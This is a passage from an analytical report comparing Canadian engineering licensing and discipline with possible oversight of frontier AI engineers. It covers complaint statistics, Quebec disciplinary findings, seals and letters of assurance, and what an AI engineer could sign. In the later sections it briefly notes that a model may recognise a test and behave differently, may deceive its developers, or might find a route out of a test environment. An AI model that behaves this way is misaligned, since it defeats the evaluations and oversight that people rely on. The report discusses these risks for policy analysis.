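| Time to deal with a complaint | 634 days (average) | 255 days (median, 2024) | 6.9 months (average) |

The times are not strictly comparable. A few cases that last for years will raise an average but not a median, and the OIQ's figure covers only the investigation. Still, these differences are probably too small to explain the gap between Ontario and the other two provinces.

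APEGA's 127 complaints came from the public, licence holders and anonymous sources. Each group supplied at least 22 complaints but fewer than half of the total. Since 2024, APEGA has been willing to investigate anonymous complaints if public safety is at risk. APEGA also received 124 inquiries, which do not start an investigation.

Most discipline in Alberta happens by agreement. Of the 20 outcomes APEGA published in 2025, 15 were "recommended orders", in which the engineer or company admits the fault and accepts a penalty. APEGA held four hearings that year, which took 11 days in total and all ended in findings of misconduct or poor work. Recommended orders save time, but they skip the hearing that would test the evidence. That would be a loss in a case about a new technology where other engineers need to learn what went wrong.

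In Quebec, the OIQ received about six complaints for every 1,000 members, more than four times Ontario's rate. Excluding the 115 files that the syndic's office opened on its own initiative or after a tip from elsewhere in the organisation, the rate is still about three times Ontario's. The OIQ probably hears about a larger share of problems, since Quebec's engineers are unlikely to cause three times as many. One possible reason is that PEO's complaint form, at the time of the 2019 review, asked complainants to explain the public interest in their complaint. Cayton thought this might put people off.

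The syndic's office closed 247 files during the year and filed 15 charges, or one for about every 4,300 members. It warned 97 engineers, and another 15 promised to correct their practice. A dissatisfied complainant can ask a review committee to consider whether the syndic should have laid charges, which its counterpart in Ontario does not do. The committee issued 19 opinions and agreed with the syndic in all of them.

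### Inspection without a complaint

Quebec also inspects engineers who have not been accused of wrongdoing. The OIQ aims to inspect about 4.5 per cent of its members each year, and in 2025–2026 its inspectors made 2,967 visits. Engineers also fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. The OIQ chooses 85 per cent of them because of a risk factor, such as their field, an insurance claim or a return to the profession after five years away. It picks the rest at random from other fields, including emerging ones.

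Most visits do not lead to drastic action. Only 30 engineers had an in-depth inspection, and the inspection committee recommended restricting 13 engineers' work while they took training or practised under supervision. But the committee also referred 44 engineers to the syndic. Quebec's engineers reported 74 cases in the same year, so inspections seem to find a useful number of problems that colleagues missed or did not report.

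OIQ inspectors examine how an engineer practises. At the OIQ's target rate, they would visit each engineer about once every 22 years, far too rarely to catch a particular bad decision. A dangerous project could start and finish between visits. Quebec is separately developing compulsory inspections of construction work, which would examine the building itself while it can still be fixed.

PEO does search for people and companies working as engineers without a licence. In 2025 it opened 387 files on suspected offenders, about three times the number of complaints it received about licence holders. Its own staff started about 60 per cent of these inquiries, and three-quarters concerned only the misuse of a title. The 2019 reviewers thought PEO spent too much on this work, given the lack of evidence that it prevented harm.

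Saskatchewan's regulator, APEGS, has moved towards investigating earlier and more often, using staff instead of overworked volunteers. It had no disciplinary actions in 2025 and took this as a sign that the approach was working. That may be right, but there could also have been no disciplinary actions if APEGS had missed every serious offence.

### Someone has to notice

A regulator that waits for complaints depends on someone noticing a fault, recognizing it as one and feeling free to report it. A homeowner can see a crack in the wall but not the missing calculation that caused it. Clients who can't judge a design can usually tell whether the bill is too high. Of PEO's active investigations, about 10 per cent concern fees or contracts, 21 per cent technical competence or negligence, and 52 per cent unprofessional conduct. These shares partly reflect which faults people notice, so they are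 a poor guide to how dangerous each kind of fault is.

In construction, many people can notice a technical fault. A municipal official reviews the drawings, a contractor has to build from them, and another engineer may take over the project later. They know the engineer's name because it is on the drawings, and most of them have a different employer from the engineer.

### Who could complain about an AI engineer?

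Few people outside a frontier AI company see an individual engineer's work. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, a user can report the answer but would not know whom to name. The user cannot tell whether an engineer skipped a test, a manager ignored the result, or a sound test missed the problem. A firm permit would help because the user could complain about the company and leave the regulator to find the people responsible.

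Colleagues know far more, but they have strong reasons to stay silent. They may own shares in the company, and they have promised to keep its secrets. Complaining anonymously, as APEGA allows, would protect them less than it protects someone who reports a cracked balcony. If only six people saw a test result, the company could probably work out who reported it.

Engineers at rival companies would recognise bad practice, but they mostly see what their competitors choose to publish. Outside evaluators see more, usually with the company's permission, but they judge the model and may never learn which employee decided to release it despite a bad result.

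Other public bodies may be the most realistic source of complaints. The OIQ has signed agreements with Quebec's anti-corruption unit, its public procurement authority and the investigators of two other professions. A government institute that tests AI models could make a similar agreement with an engineering regulator if the law allowed the institute to share a company's confidential information.

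The regulator could also look for misconduct itself. Ontario's registrar can appoint an investigator only on reasonable and probable grounds, which secrecy makes hard to obtain. PEO's staff told the 2019 reviewers that they did not often use this power even in ordinary engineering. Under an inspection programme like Quebec's, the regulator can inspect engineers without suspecting them of anything. Because only a handful of companies build frontier AI, inspectors could visit every licensed engineer each year and ask to see unfavourable test results. The main difficulty would be hiring inspectors who understood the results, because many people with that expertise already work for the companies.

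### Two years is a long time in AI

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. If someone had filed a complaint about it that day and the case had taken 634 days, PEO's average in 2025, the Complaints Committee would have finished in December 2024. By then OpenAI had also released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and o1. At the OIQ's average of 6.9 months, the investigation would have ended in October 2023, a few weeks before GPT-4 Turbo came out. Companies now release models more often, so even at the OIQ's pace, an investigation that began today would end after several newer models had come out.

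A slow case might still do some good. Engineers who expect someone to examine their decisions in two years have a reason to keep proper records and to object to a reckless plan. But this works only if they think an examination is likely, and PEO refers one case a year for every 9,100 licences. Delay also makes a fair judgment harder, because the panel has to decide what a careful engineer would have done at the time, and the accepted tests may have changed twice since then.

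An emergency suspension would be faster, but it would stop only the engineer. The company could give the work to someone else, and any model it had already released would keep running. When PEO's deputy registrar warns a building official about an unsafe building, the official can order people to stay out. A warning about an AI model would need to reach an authority with similar power over the model, such as a government body that licenses models.

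## What engineers are disciplined for

Quebec has published its engineers' disciplinary decisions online since June 2001, so outsiders can count which rules engineers are disciplined for breaking. *Canary in the Mine* (Mackenzie, Kesavan and colleagues, 2025) does this for 387 decisions from 2010 to 2024. The paper was meant to improve the teaching of engineering ethics, but its figures also help test the suspicion that licensed AI engineers would be disciplined mostly for small offences.

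### Counting broken rules in Quebec

The researchers had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, summarise each decision. The model then listed the charges on which the disciplinary council had found the engineer guilty, along with the article of the code of ethics that each charge cited. The researchers counted each article only once per decision, even if the engineer had broken it many times, so that a few people with very long charge sheets could not dominate the figures.

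To check the model's work, people read 77 of the decisions, with each year represented proportionally, and made their own lists of articles. The model missed none of the articles on the human lists, but it added some that did not belong. Most of these errors came from charges on which the council had suspended proceedings, or from old charges that the council repeated when setting a penalty. On average, the two lists for a decision overlapped by about 92 per cent. That is accurate enough to show which rules come up most often, though the totals are probably a little too high.

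The study counted 668 findings, or about 1.7 per decision. A "finding" means that the council held, in one decision, that an engineer had broken one article. The study covered only the code of ethics, so it excludes offences under Quebec's other laws on the professions.

Eight articles account for 457 of the 668 findings. The figures below come from the study, and the descriptions follow the OIQ's *Code of ethics of engineers*.

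| Article | What engineers must do | 2010–2014 | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.02.01 | Fulfil their obligations with integrity | 18 | 49 | 26 | 93 |
| 3.02.08 | Avoid dishonest or doubtful practices, and not tolerate them | 7 | 55 | 11 | 73 |
| 2.04 | Give opinions only with sufficient knowledge and honest convictions | 15 | 10 | 41 | 66 |
| 3.02.04 | Avoid incomplete or contradictory advice and unclear plans | 11 | 11 | 38 | 60 |
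| 3.05.03 | Stay independent and avoid conflicts of interest | 9 | 39 | 6 | 54 |
| 2.01 | Consider the effects of their work on people, property and the environment | 10 | 16 | 25 | 51 |
| 3.04.01 | Seal their own plans, and not those of unsupervised outsiders | 10 | 8 | 13 | 31 |
| 3.01.01 | Consider their ability and means before accepting work | 4 | 13 | 12 | 29 |
| All articles | | 134 | 269 | 265 | 668 |

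In their discussion, Mackenzie and colleagues call 3.02.08 the most cited article, but their own table shows 20 more findings under 3.02.01.

The code groups its articles under headings. Integrity toward clients accounts for 260 findings, duties to the public for 131, and independence for 68. The seal and signature account for 41, diligence for 37, relations with the OIQ and colleagues for 36, and general duties to clients, such as not taking on work beyond one's ability, for 32. Fees and acts that harm the dignity of the profession account for 22 each. The other 19 come under headings with fewer findings, such as professional secrecy.

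### A third of the findings seem to concern technical work

The headings are a poor guide to what the engineer did wrong. Article 3.02.04 comes under integrity, but an engineer could break it with a drawing that leaves out the size of a beam. Mackenzie and colleagues describe article 2.04 as a duty to be honest and transparent with the public, but it also requires engineers to know enough before they give an opinion. An engineer who declares a foundation sound without finding out what soil it stands on would break this rule, even if the opinion was sincere.

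The OIQ seems to treat these articles as rules about competence. Its *Tableau explicatif du projet de nouveau Code de déontologie des ingénieurs* compares its draft of a new code with the present one. The draft moves 2.04 and 3.02.04 into a section on competence, together with 3.01.01, the rule against taking on work that one cannot do properly. These three articles account for 155 findings, or 23 per cent of the total.

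Article 2.01 is a less certain case. The draft code keeps it as a general duty to the public, but an engineer who ignores what a design could do to people's lives and health has usually done poor technical work. Including it brings the total to 219 findings, or 33 per cent. (Thirteen of these may not belong, because they cite parts of article 2.01 that the code does not contain. They may come from another regulation. Without them the share is 31 per cent.)

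From 2020 to 2024, the most recent period, the same articles made up 123 of 265 findings, or 46 per cent. Nearly half of what the council punished therefore seems to have concerned the quality of engineering work or its effects on the public.

This estimate relies on the wording of the rules rather than the facts of each case. A dishonest engineer can also break article 2.04 by giving an opinion they do not believe. A single bad report might break three of the four articles, so the 219 findings may come from far fewer decisions.

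The study does not explain why technical findings rose so much after 2019. Findings about fees and diligence also rose, from 6 in 2015–2019 to 47 in 2020–2024. Such findings often start with an unhappy client, so perhaps more clients complained and the OIQ discovered bad work while investigating. The OIQ may also have had more time for ordinary cases after dealing with a wave of corruption.

### The corruption cases

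In late 2011 Quebec set up the Charbonneau Commission, a public inquiry into the management of public construction contracts. It exposed decades of corruption and collusion linked to the financing of political parties, according to Jobboom's *Spotlight on ethics in engineering*. In a typical collusion scheme, firms that should be competing agree in advance who will win a contract, and taxpayers pay an inflated price.

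The effect on discipline appeared several years later. Of the 54 findings about independence and conflicts of interest under article 3.05.03, 39 date from 2015 to 2019. Mackenzie and colleagues suggest that this peak may reflect delayed enforcement or closer scrutiny after the Commission. Findings under other articles fit the same explanation. In those five years, the council made 12 of its 16 findings about paying for contracts and all nine of its findings about persuading a colleague to break the law. Findings about dishonest or doubtful practices rose from 7 in 2010–2014 to 55 in 2015–2019, then fell to 11.

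The eightfold rise in findings of dishonest or doubtful practices in 2015–2019, and the fall from 2020, probably reflect changes in how hard anyone was looking rather than in engineers' honesty. Before the inquiry, the disciplinary system had apparently caught only a small part of a very large problem. The Commission may not have been the only cause of the increase, because the council made about twice as many findings of all kinds in 2015–2019 as in the previous five years. But the share concerning dishonest or doubtful practices also rose, from 5 to 20 per cent.

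The same thing could happen in AI. If every frontier company weakened its safety tests in the same way, engineers might come to see this as normal and nobody would complain. The industry's disciplinary record would then look clean until a government inquiry, a journalist or an accident revealed the practice.

Collusion is also more serious than the phrase "unprofessional conduct" suggests, because it can cost the public a great deal of money and weaken safety checks. An engineer who takes money from a contractor has a reason to overlook weak concrete. An AI engineer whose shares will gain value if a model is released on time has a similar reason to overlook a worrying test result, though shares are a legal and normal part of AI engineers' pay.

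### Complaints in Ontario and Alberta

Technical problems make up a smaller share of cases in Ontario, at about a fifth of PEO's active investigations, while unprofessional conduct makes up about half. The technical share of new complaints is probably even lower, because cases that need expert reports take longer to close and so are overrepresented among active investigations.

In Alberta, each complaint alleges unprofessional conduct, unskilled practice or both. Of the 127 complaints that APEGA received in 2025, 95 appear to have concerned only unprofessional conduct, 28 both, and 4 only unskilled practice. About a quarter therefore had some technical element.

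The outcomes published in the same year have almost the same mix. APEGA's *Discipline Decisions & Orders* lists 19 for 2025, of which 14 concern only unprofessional conduct, 1 concerns only unskilled practice, and 4 concern both. Over about the past five years, 35 of 95 outcomes (37 per cent) involved unskilled practice, usually together with unprofessional conduct. That share is close to the estimate for Quebec, although the Quebec study counted broken rules rather than cases.

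These labels may understate how many cases began with bad engineering. Most Alberta cases end in an agreement, and an engineer may find it easier to admit to poor records than to a dangerous design. A regulator may also prefer the charge that is easier to prove. But the labels may also overstate the number, since an investigator looking into a billing dispute may find a badly designed beam.

APEGA has tried to focus more on technical work. In 2024 it hired a manager to sort incoming complaints and give priority to unskilled practice, which it considers a greater risk to the public. It also began rating each case's risk from low to critical, based on public safety and the chance of a repeat. Engineers with minor conduct problems now get a letter of advice instead of a referral to discipline. The 2025 outcomes don't yet show a clear effect, but many of those cases began before the change.

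Because of this sorting, Alberta's published cases should be more serious on average than complaints overall. The letters of advice, which regulators do not publish, would be a better place to look for evidence that regulators care mostly about minor matters.

### Ordinary cases

In its 2022 annual report, APEGA gave three examples of what it disciplines people for: designing unsafe buildings, billing clients fraudulently, and using an engineering stamp illegally. The cases that reach the public usually concern one engineer and a few projects, and seldom involve a famous disaster.

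Three disciplinary outcomes from British Columbia in mid-2026 are fairly ordinary. In the first, an engineer admitted misconduct in his work on a structure in Williams Lake (Engineers and Geoscientists BC, 2026). He signed a consent order, which settles a case by agreement, and cannot apply for reinstatement for two years. In the second, the regulator cancelled an engineer's registration and set the same two-year wait. In the third, a panel found against the engineer in September 2025 but did not decide on the penalty and costs until June 2026.

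In Ontario, the typical disciplined engineer seems to run a small business. PEO's *Information on Discipline Hearings (Gazette)* lists about 24 cases against named engineers from 2021 to 2024, and 17 of those cases also name a company. Several of the companies' names include the engineer's surname or initials. The decisions name few employees of large organisations.

There are several possible reasons. A homeowner or building official who deals with a one-person firm knows whom to complain about. A large firm can correct a mistake before it leaves the office, or dismiss the person responsible without telling anyone. Ontario's industrial exception also means that some engineers in manufacturing do not need a licence. An engineer who works alone may have nobody to check the calculations, so small firms could also make more mistakes.

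People who build frontier AI are much more like the engineers who rarely appear in this list. They work in teams inside large companies and have no individual clients. The Ontario cases show that a regulator can discipline a consultant who produces a bad design for a customer, but they provide little evidence of how it would handle one of 200 people who worked on a model.

### Is most of it minor?

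Quebec's rules on fees, diligence, clients' access to their documents, and advertising resemble standards of customer service. They account for a small part of the record, with 68 findings, or 10 per cent of the total, though the share was 19 per cent in 2020–2024. Some of these breaches were probably not minor. An engineer who broke the rule on diligence by failing to answer a client for three months may have only delayed an invoice, or may have left a weak balcony in use.

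The other findings are just as hard to rank. The rule on sealing plans covers both an engineer who forgot to stamp a harmless drawing and one who stamped a stranger's bridge design without reading it. The study did not record how much harm each engineer caused or risked, or what penalty the council imposed. Mackenzie and colleagues also note that their data show the number of offences, not their severity.

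They also write that the most common offences are those that are easy to prove under clear rules, but their table only weakly supports this. The article with the most findings requires engineers to act "with integrity", a very vague requirement, while the much clearer rules on seals and signatures led to only 41 findings. The integrity article may be cited so often because a prosecutor can add it to almost any charge.

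The figures show that Quebec's council has often punished engineers for corruption and for what looks like poor technical work, so the simplest version of the claim that licensing only punishes minor misconduct is wrong. They do not show that this discipline prevented any disasters, because a council could deal only with serious offences and still act too late in every case.

Defenders of licensing can reply that its main benefit never appears in a disciplinary record. An engineer who refuses to sign an unsafe design because she might lose her licence commits no offence, and the client who then has the design fixed has no reason to complain. This is a fair point, but a regulator that deterred nobody could make the same argument. The empty 2025 disciplinary record of APEGS in Saskatchewan is hard to interpret for the same reason.

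Some evidence suggests that deterrence has limits. At least five names appear in more than one case on Alberta's list, so punishment did not keep everyone from reoffending. About a third of the 95 recent outcomes omit the name of the engineer or company, which must reduce the fear of publicity. But repeat offenders are a poor sample of the profession, since the people most easily deterred are missing from the list.

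To measure deterrence, a researcher would need evidence from outside the disciplinary system, such as how often similar structures fail with and without a licensed engineer, or how many designs in a random sample have dangerous faults. The researcher could then use discipline figures to estimate what share of the faults the regulator had found. Without such a comparison, a fall in findings could mean that engineers had become more careful or that the regulator had become less thorough.

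### What the same charges would mean in AI

Several of the rules that Quebec enforces most often would fit frontier AI work quite well. An engineer might test a new model for two days with a few simple questions, then tell the company's leadership that it cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. Under a rule like article 2.04, a tribunal could ask whether the engineer knew enough to say this. An engineer whose safety report left out the tests the model had failed could be charged under a rule like article 3.02.04 with presenting an incomplete document.

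Neither offence would be minor if executives relied on the report in deciding to release the model. An engineer who expected a tribunal to read the report later might test for another month, or write that the results were inconclusive. Such charges seem practical, since Quebec's council made 126 findings under these two articles in fifteen years. However, the council could usually judge an engineer's work against established methods, whereas AI engineers may disagree about how much testing is enough.

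Precedents are harder to find for conflicts between engineers and their employers, which might matter most when managers want to release a model against its testers' advice. Like Ontario, Quebec requires engineers to warn of the consequences when someone overrules them on a technical matter. Under article 3.02.07, they must give the client this warning in writing, and the OIQ's code counts an employer as a client. The study recorded no findings under this article or under the paragraph that forbids engineers in management to limit the professional independence of the engineers who work for them. It recorded only one under the duty to report dangerous work.

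Perhaps nearly all engineers give the written warning, because it is easy and protects them later. Many may also stay silent without anyone finding out. An employer who ignored the advice is unlikely to complain that the engineer failed to repeat it in writing, and colleagues may never learn about the conversation. Prosecutors may also handle these cases under broader articles, such as the one on integrity.

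## Signing for a design, and the standards a signature rests on

An employer can ignore an engineer's written warning, but an engineer can sometimes stop a project by withholding a signature, though only if someone else, such as a building official, requires it. The signature also means little unless other engineers can check the work behind it. Frontier AI companies produce several documents that an engineer could sign, but engineers have no accepted test for some of the most important claims in them.

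### What a seal means

Ontario engineers must seal, sign and date every finished engineering document they prepare or take responsibility for, according to PEO's *Use of the Professional Engineer's Seal* (2022). The rule covers reports, designs and electronic models as well as drawings. Engineers must state what the document is for and may limit their responsibility to part of it. They may not seal drafts. Only the person who takes responsibility for the engineering should seal a document, though some managers think they should seal everything their department issues.

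In a 1993 case about construction drawings, the Supreme Court of Canada held that an engineer's seal shows that a qualified engineer prepared the drawing, but "is not a guarantee of accuracy". Courts decide who was negligent by looking at who prepared or approved the work, whether or not anyone sealed it. The seal matters more in a disciplinary hearing, because the panel presumes that the person who sealed a document took responsibility for it. An engineer who leaves the seal off is still responsible for careless work.

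Ontario makes an exception for documents prepared solely for an engineer's employer, which the engineer does not have to seal. Much of the paperwork behind a frontier model is internal, so under the same rule a company could decide to release a model without any sealed documents. The engineers would still be responsible for their work, but an investigator would first have to find out who did what.

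### Signing for other people's work

An engineer who takes responsibility for an unlicensed person's work must meet the same standard as if they had done the work themselves, according to PEO's *Assuming Responsibility and Supervising Engineering Work Guideline* (2018). They should write a supervision plan before the project starts and review the work as it develops. They do not have to make every decision, because accepted codes can guide much of the detail, but their staff should not make independent engineering decisions without their approval.

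British Columbia has a stricter rule, which also covers work for a firm's internal use. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Guide to the Standard for Direct Supervision* (2023) requires supervisors to do more than review the finished work. Engineers may supervise only work they have the experience and expertise to do themselves, and must keep records of their supervision. The guide sets no maximum number of staff, but an engineer who can't keep up must refuse to supervise more people.

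The guide describes fictional engineers who use their seals improperly. The chief engineer of a large firm seals everything his staff produce but rarely studies their designs, because he trusts his careful hiring. Another engineer seals roof-truss drawings by his clients' technicians, though he seldom contacts the technicians and has no software to check the drawings. A third seals documents in every discipline her team covers, including disciplines she doesn't know.

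The usual offences involving a seal are signing without a proper review and signing outside one's competence. The related rules are among those Quebec enforces most often.

The head of a frontier AI project would resemble the chief engineer in the first example. Hardly anyone has the expertise to train a large model, judge whether it could help someone make a virus, and secure the computers it runs on. Under British Columbia's rule, one person could not supervise and sign for all this work.

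The construction industry deals with this by dividing responsibility. Each discipline has its own signer, and a named engineer, the engineer of record, is responsible for a design or structure as a whole. In British Columbia, the structural engineer of record has general responsibility for a building's main structure and for whether the secondary parts conform with it, according to Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Designated Structural Engineer Requirements*. In Ontario, the "primary structural engineer" has a similar role, coordinating the structural work of several engineers.

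An AI model could also have an engineer of record, who would coordinate signers for training, security and each kind of dangerous capability. The engineer of record would need to look for gaps between the signers' reports. For example, one team might test a filter on a version of the model that another team then retrains. Both teams could sign truthful reports even though nobody had tested the filter on the retrained model.

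### Where the power to refuse comes from

British Columbia requires standard forms called letters of assurance for many buildings. According to *Letters of Assurance for Part 9 Buildings*, the province introduced them to avoid failures like the collapse at Station Square, a shopping centre in Burnaby. The signatures come at several points:

1. Before the municipality issues a building permit, the owner must submit a letter confirming that they have hired a coordinating architect or engineer, who works out which disciplines the project needs.
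2. Before construction starts on their part of the building, each professional of record must submit a letter of their own. The Government of British Columbia's *Assurance of Professional Design and Commitment for Field Review* (2024) covers both the design and a promise to inspect the work. They also seal the permit plans, after checking that the plans substantially comply with the building code.
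3. During construction, the professional keeps a record of inspections and of any corrections.
4. After completion, but before the municipality's final inspection, each professional signs a second letter about the inspections and whether the work complied.

An owner who cannot get one of these letters cannot properly go ahead with the building, even if they think the engineer is wrong. The licence allows the engineer to sign, but the need for the letter gives the engineer power over the owner. An engineer with the same licence who writes an internal report at a factory may have no such power.

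According to a guide from the Town of St. Marys, Ontario also requires engineers to review construction and report to the municipality, and the owner cannot reduce these reviews by contract. Contracts and funding rules can add other conditions. PEO (2019) listed Ontario laws that gave engineers a role in approving payments to builders. A bank or insurer could similarly refuse to deal with an AI company until an engineer signs a safety report.

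However, if an engineer refuses to sign, the owner can look for a more agreeable one. AIBC, which regulates British Columbia's architects, acknowledges that architects and other consultants sometimes come under pressure to issue "qualified" letters of assurance, a practice it does not support. A refusal is much more effective if the next engineer would also refuse, which is likely only when both apply the same standard.

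The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 260/08* (2008) sets a standard for when an engineer must refuse to complete a report on a drinking water system. An engineer who finds a breach of certain treatment rules that could send improperly treated water to users must immediately tell the owner in writing. The engineer may not complete the report until the owner has made changes and the engineer is satisfied that the system complies. The same rule applies to any other engineer the owner approaches.

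A legislature can create a new document for engineers to sign. In 2015, for example, Ontario began requiring a licensed engineering practitioner to prepare a report on the carbon dioxide emissions of certain alternative fuels, according to The Voice (2020). A legislature could similarly require a sealed safety report for AI models, but this would stop a release only if the company could not proceed without the report. A company could make its own rule that no model goes out without an engineer's signature, but the executives who made the rule could also waive it, perhaps just when it was needed. A personal licence would therefore work best alongside model licensing, with a government office that refused to approve a model until the engineers had signed.

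### What another engineer can check

A signature on a building design is testable because codes and standards set the strength each part must have. Suppose the permanent weight of a floor bends a steel beam with a force of 40 units, and people and furniture add 60. Canadian codes typically multiply the first figure by 1.25 and the second by 1.5, so the beam needs a strength of 50 + 90 = 140. The steel standard counts 90 per cent of a beam's calculated strength. A beam with a calculated strength of 150 therefore counts as 135 and fails the check, even though the expected load is 100.

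Any competent engineer with the same drawings should get the same answer. If someone had sealed the design anyway, a disciplinary panel could prove the error from the calculation alone, even if the floor never collapsed. The safety margin also allows for some things the engineer may not know about, such as a weak batch of steel or an unusually crowded party.

Other decisions, such as how many soil samples to take before designing a foundation, need more judgment. An expert witness, usually an experienced engineer in the same field, can tell the panel what a competent engineer would have done. This works well when most experts would give roughly the same answer.

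Ontario has few binding technical standards for engineers. In 2019 Cayton found that they related "primarily to structural engineering". Because Ontario's law requires such standards to be in regulations, the regulator, PEO, was more likely to issue guidelines, which it could update more easily. But PEO had received legal advice that it could not discipline an engineer for breaking a guideline. Others disputed this, and Cayton urged PEO to be more willing to test its powers in court.

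The regulation now covers the design and construction of buildings, the demolition of buildings and other structures, drinking water reports, environmental site assessments and tower crane inspections. Tower cranes were the last subject added, in 2016. Some of the requirements are mainly about paperwork. For example, the engineer for certain buildings must attach a table with 22 headings to the top sheet of the drawings.

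Ontario can still discipline an engineer in another field for negligence, but it may need an expert to explain what the engineer should have done. In other provinces, panels can also draw on published guidance. Alberta's regulator, APEGA, publishes practice standards against which its boards can judge an engineer's conduct, and British Columbia's regulator can use its supervision guide as evidence in a hearing. AI engineers could therefore face discipline before anyone has written a complete code for their field, though finding experts who agree with one another would be a harder problem than the lack of a code.

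### What regulators tell engineers who use AI

Canadian regulators agree that engineers remain responsible for work they do with AI tools. The *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) from PEGNL, the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, adds that an engineer facing discipline cannot use the software as a defence.

Guidance differs on how well the engineer must understand the tool. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024), which Professional Engineers Ontario has adopted as a guideline, tells engineers not to rely on AI for work involving safety risks unless they understand the reasoning behind its output. A strict reading would rule out large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, for such work, because even their developers can only partly explain how they reach an answer.

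PEGNL is more permissive. It accepts that for most tools built on large language models, full verification "may not be practical", and asks for a more thorough independent review of their output. It also expects engineers to test a tool on problems with known answers.

This is sensible when the engineer has another way to get the right answer. If an AI tool designs a beam, the engineer can redo the calculation. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) 101* (Longo, Shannon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts how long parts of a steel bridge will last. The engineer compares its predictions with inspection results, finds out what kinds of bridges the model was trained on, and reports a range instead of a single number.

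An engineer who signs for a frontier model itself can't check it this way, because people will use it for many tasks that nobody has listed. The advice for users also depends partly on what the AI company tells them. PEGNL expects engineers to show that a tool comes from a reputable provider with documented limitations and public commitments to responsible AI, so they may rely on a safety document that no licensed engineer has signed.

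Alberta has gone furthest in applying its rules to developers. According to APEGA's *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), licensed professionals must validate and authenticate any AI products they create in their practice, and APEGA will review complaints about this work. But the rule applies only to licence holders, and the guidance gives no method for validating a general-purpose model.

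Most AI standards are voluntary, but PEGNL includes one, ISO/IEC 42001, in its minimum checks on an AI tool and warns that engineers who ignore its guidelines could face discipline. However, the standard concerns how an organisation manages AI and has no equivalent of the beam calculation, so a company could follow it carefully and still release a dangerous model.

### Four documents an AI engineer might sign

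**An evaluation result** is probably the easiest to sign. The signer could confirm which model version the team tested, what tools the model had, how many attempts it made and how the team scored its answers. Another team could repeat the test. Under a similar rule for some building tests in British Columbia, the professional specifies the test, confirms that it took place and keeps the records, but does not promise a particular result (AIBC 2018).

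If a model failed to do something during a test, the signer still could not confirm that it is unable to do it. A more skilled user might word the request better, and a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Small changes to a question can also produce very different answers.

Even a perfectly run test provides little evidence about rare failures. Suppose evaluators ask a model for dangerous help *n* times, independently, and it refuses every time. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*. After 300 refusals, the failure rate could still be 1 per cent. Showing that it was below one in a million would take about three million attempts without a failure. The calculation also assumes that real users ask the same kinds of questions as the evaluators, but an attacker will look for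 questions that work.

An engineer could also sign for the safety of a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face hack. Whether a test computer can reach the internet is a fairly conventional engineering question, and a separate security team can try to break out of the test environment before the test starts. The team would have a clear task, though it might miss a route that a capable model later finds.

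**A risk report** brings together the company's test results, its safeguards and its view of the remaining danger. A signer could check that the figures match the records, that the report includes the unfavourable results and that the safeguards were running on the date given. These checks would make it harder for a company to hide a failed test. Ontario's rule about stating a document's purpose would also help. If an engineer signed a report on a model's use by 500 employees, executives could not honestly present it as support for a public release.

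The signer could not verify that the report lists every serious risk, or that its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is right. Engineers can estimate how often a common pump fails because they have records of thousands of failures. Nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes, so a figure such as "one in 10,000" would mostly be the judgment of the people who wrote it.

**A safety case** is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a main claim, such as "releasing this model will not help a novice make a biological weapon", into smaller claims that evidence can support. The company might argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or that its filters would block the answers. A signer could check whether the conclusion follows and whether evidence supports each claim, and could ask outside experts to attack the weakest step. Different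 specialists could seal different parts.

No signer could verify every step of the safety argument. If the argument depends on the model not deceiving its developers, current methods for examining the model's internal workings can provide clues but no proof. Calling a model "safe enough" also means deciding how much risk the public should accept. Building codes set that level for structural engineers, but an AI engineer would have to use the company's threshold unless a government set one.

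Approval to start a training run comes before there is a model to test. The signer could check the security of the computers, the filtering of the training data, the plan for monitoring the run, the conditions for stopping it, and whether the team had finished testing the previous model. They could not verify what the new model would be able to do. Developers can often predict its average performance from smaller models, but predicting a particular dangerous skill is harder.

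British Columbia's two letters offer a better pattern than a single approval. An engineer could sign for the training plan at the start and promise to test the model at set points, then sign again before anyone in the company used it. The comparison is imperfect because an unfinished building seldom endangers people outside the site, while a partly trained model might already be worth stealing or might cause harm during a test.

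### Standards before the science is complete

Supporters of early standards can point out that engineers have rarely waited for a full theory before writing them. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued its first boiler code in the 1910s, decades before engineers could calculate how a crack grows in steel. Inspectors could still fill a boiler with water at more than its working pressure and see whether it held. Sharma similarly suggests that AI engineers begin by prohibiting the worst practices.

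But the boiler makers could measure pressure and add a margin, and boilers exploded often enough for engineers to learn which rules worked. Nobody knows how to measure a frontier model's tendency to cause a catastrophe, so it is unclear what a "safety factor" of two would mean. People also should not have to learn which rules work for AI from a series of catastrophes.

Critics can also argue that a signature without a test spreads blame without reducing risk. A signature may even make others less careful. PEO cites a 1998 case in which an Ontario court relieved a municipality of liability because it had consistently relied on engineers' structural plans. Relying on engineers is reasonable when they can check a structure properly. If a government relied in the same way on an engineer's statement that an AI model was safe, it might stop asking its own questions, and executives would have the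 engineer to blame.

This objection is strong against a seal that means "this model is safe", but much weaker against narrower statements that another engineer could check today, such as "the team ran these tests on this version" or "the report leaves out no failed test". A regulator could also copy Ontario's drinking water rule without waiting for better science. Under such a rule, an engineer who found that a model gave working instructions for a weapon would have to tell the company in writing, and could not complete the safety report until someone had fixed the problem and the engineer had retested the model.

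## What discipline did after engineering disasters

Early on 4 August 2014, a dam at the Mount Polley copper and gold mine in British Columbia gave way. It held back tailings, the ground-up rock and water left after a mine extracts the metal. About 17 million cubic metres of water and 8 million cubic metres of tailings and other material escaped into Polley Lake, Hazeltine Creek and Quesnel Lake, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Mount Polley Mine Tailings Dam Breach* (2016). Nobody died, but the environmental damage was serious.

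The province's engineering regulator, Engineers and Geoscientists BC, disciplined three engineers who had worked on the dam. It finished the cases in March 2022, more than seven and a half years after the collapse. It published decisions that explained its reasons at length, so outsiders can compare the conduct it punished with the causes of the collapse.

### Why the dam failed

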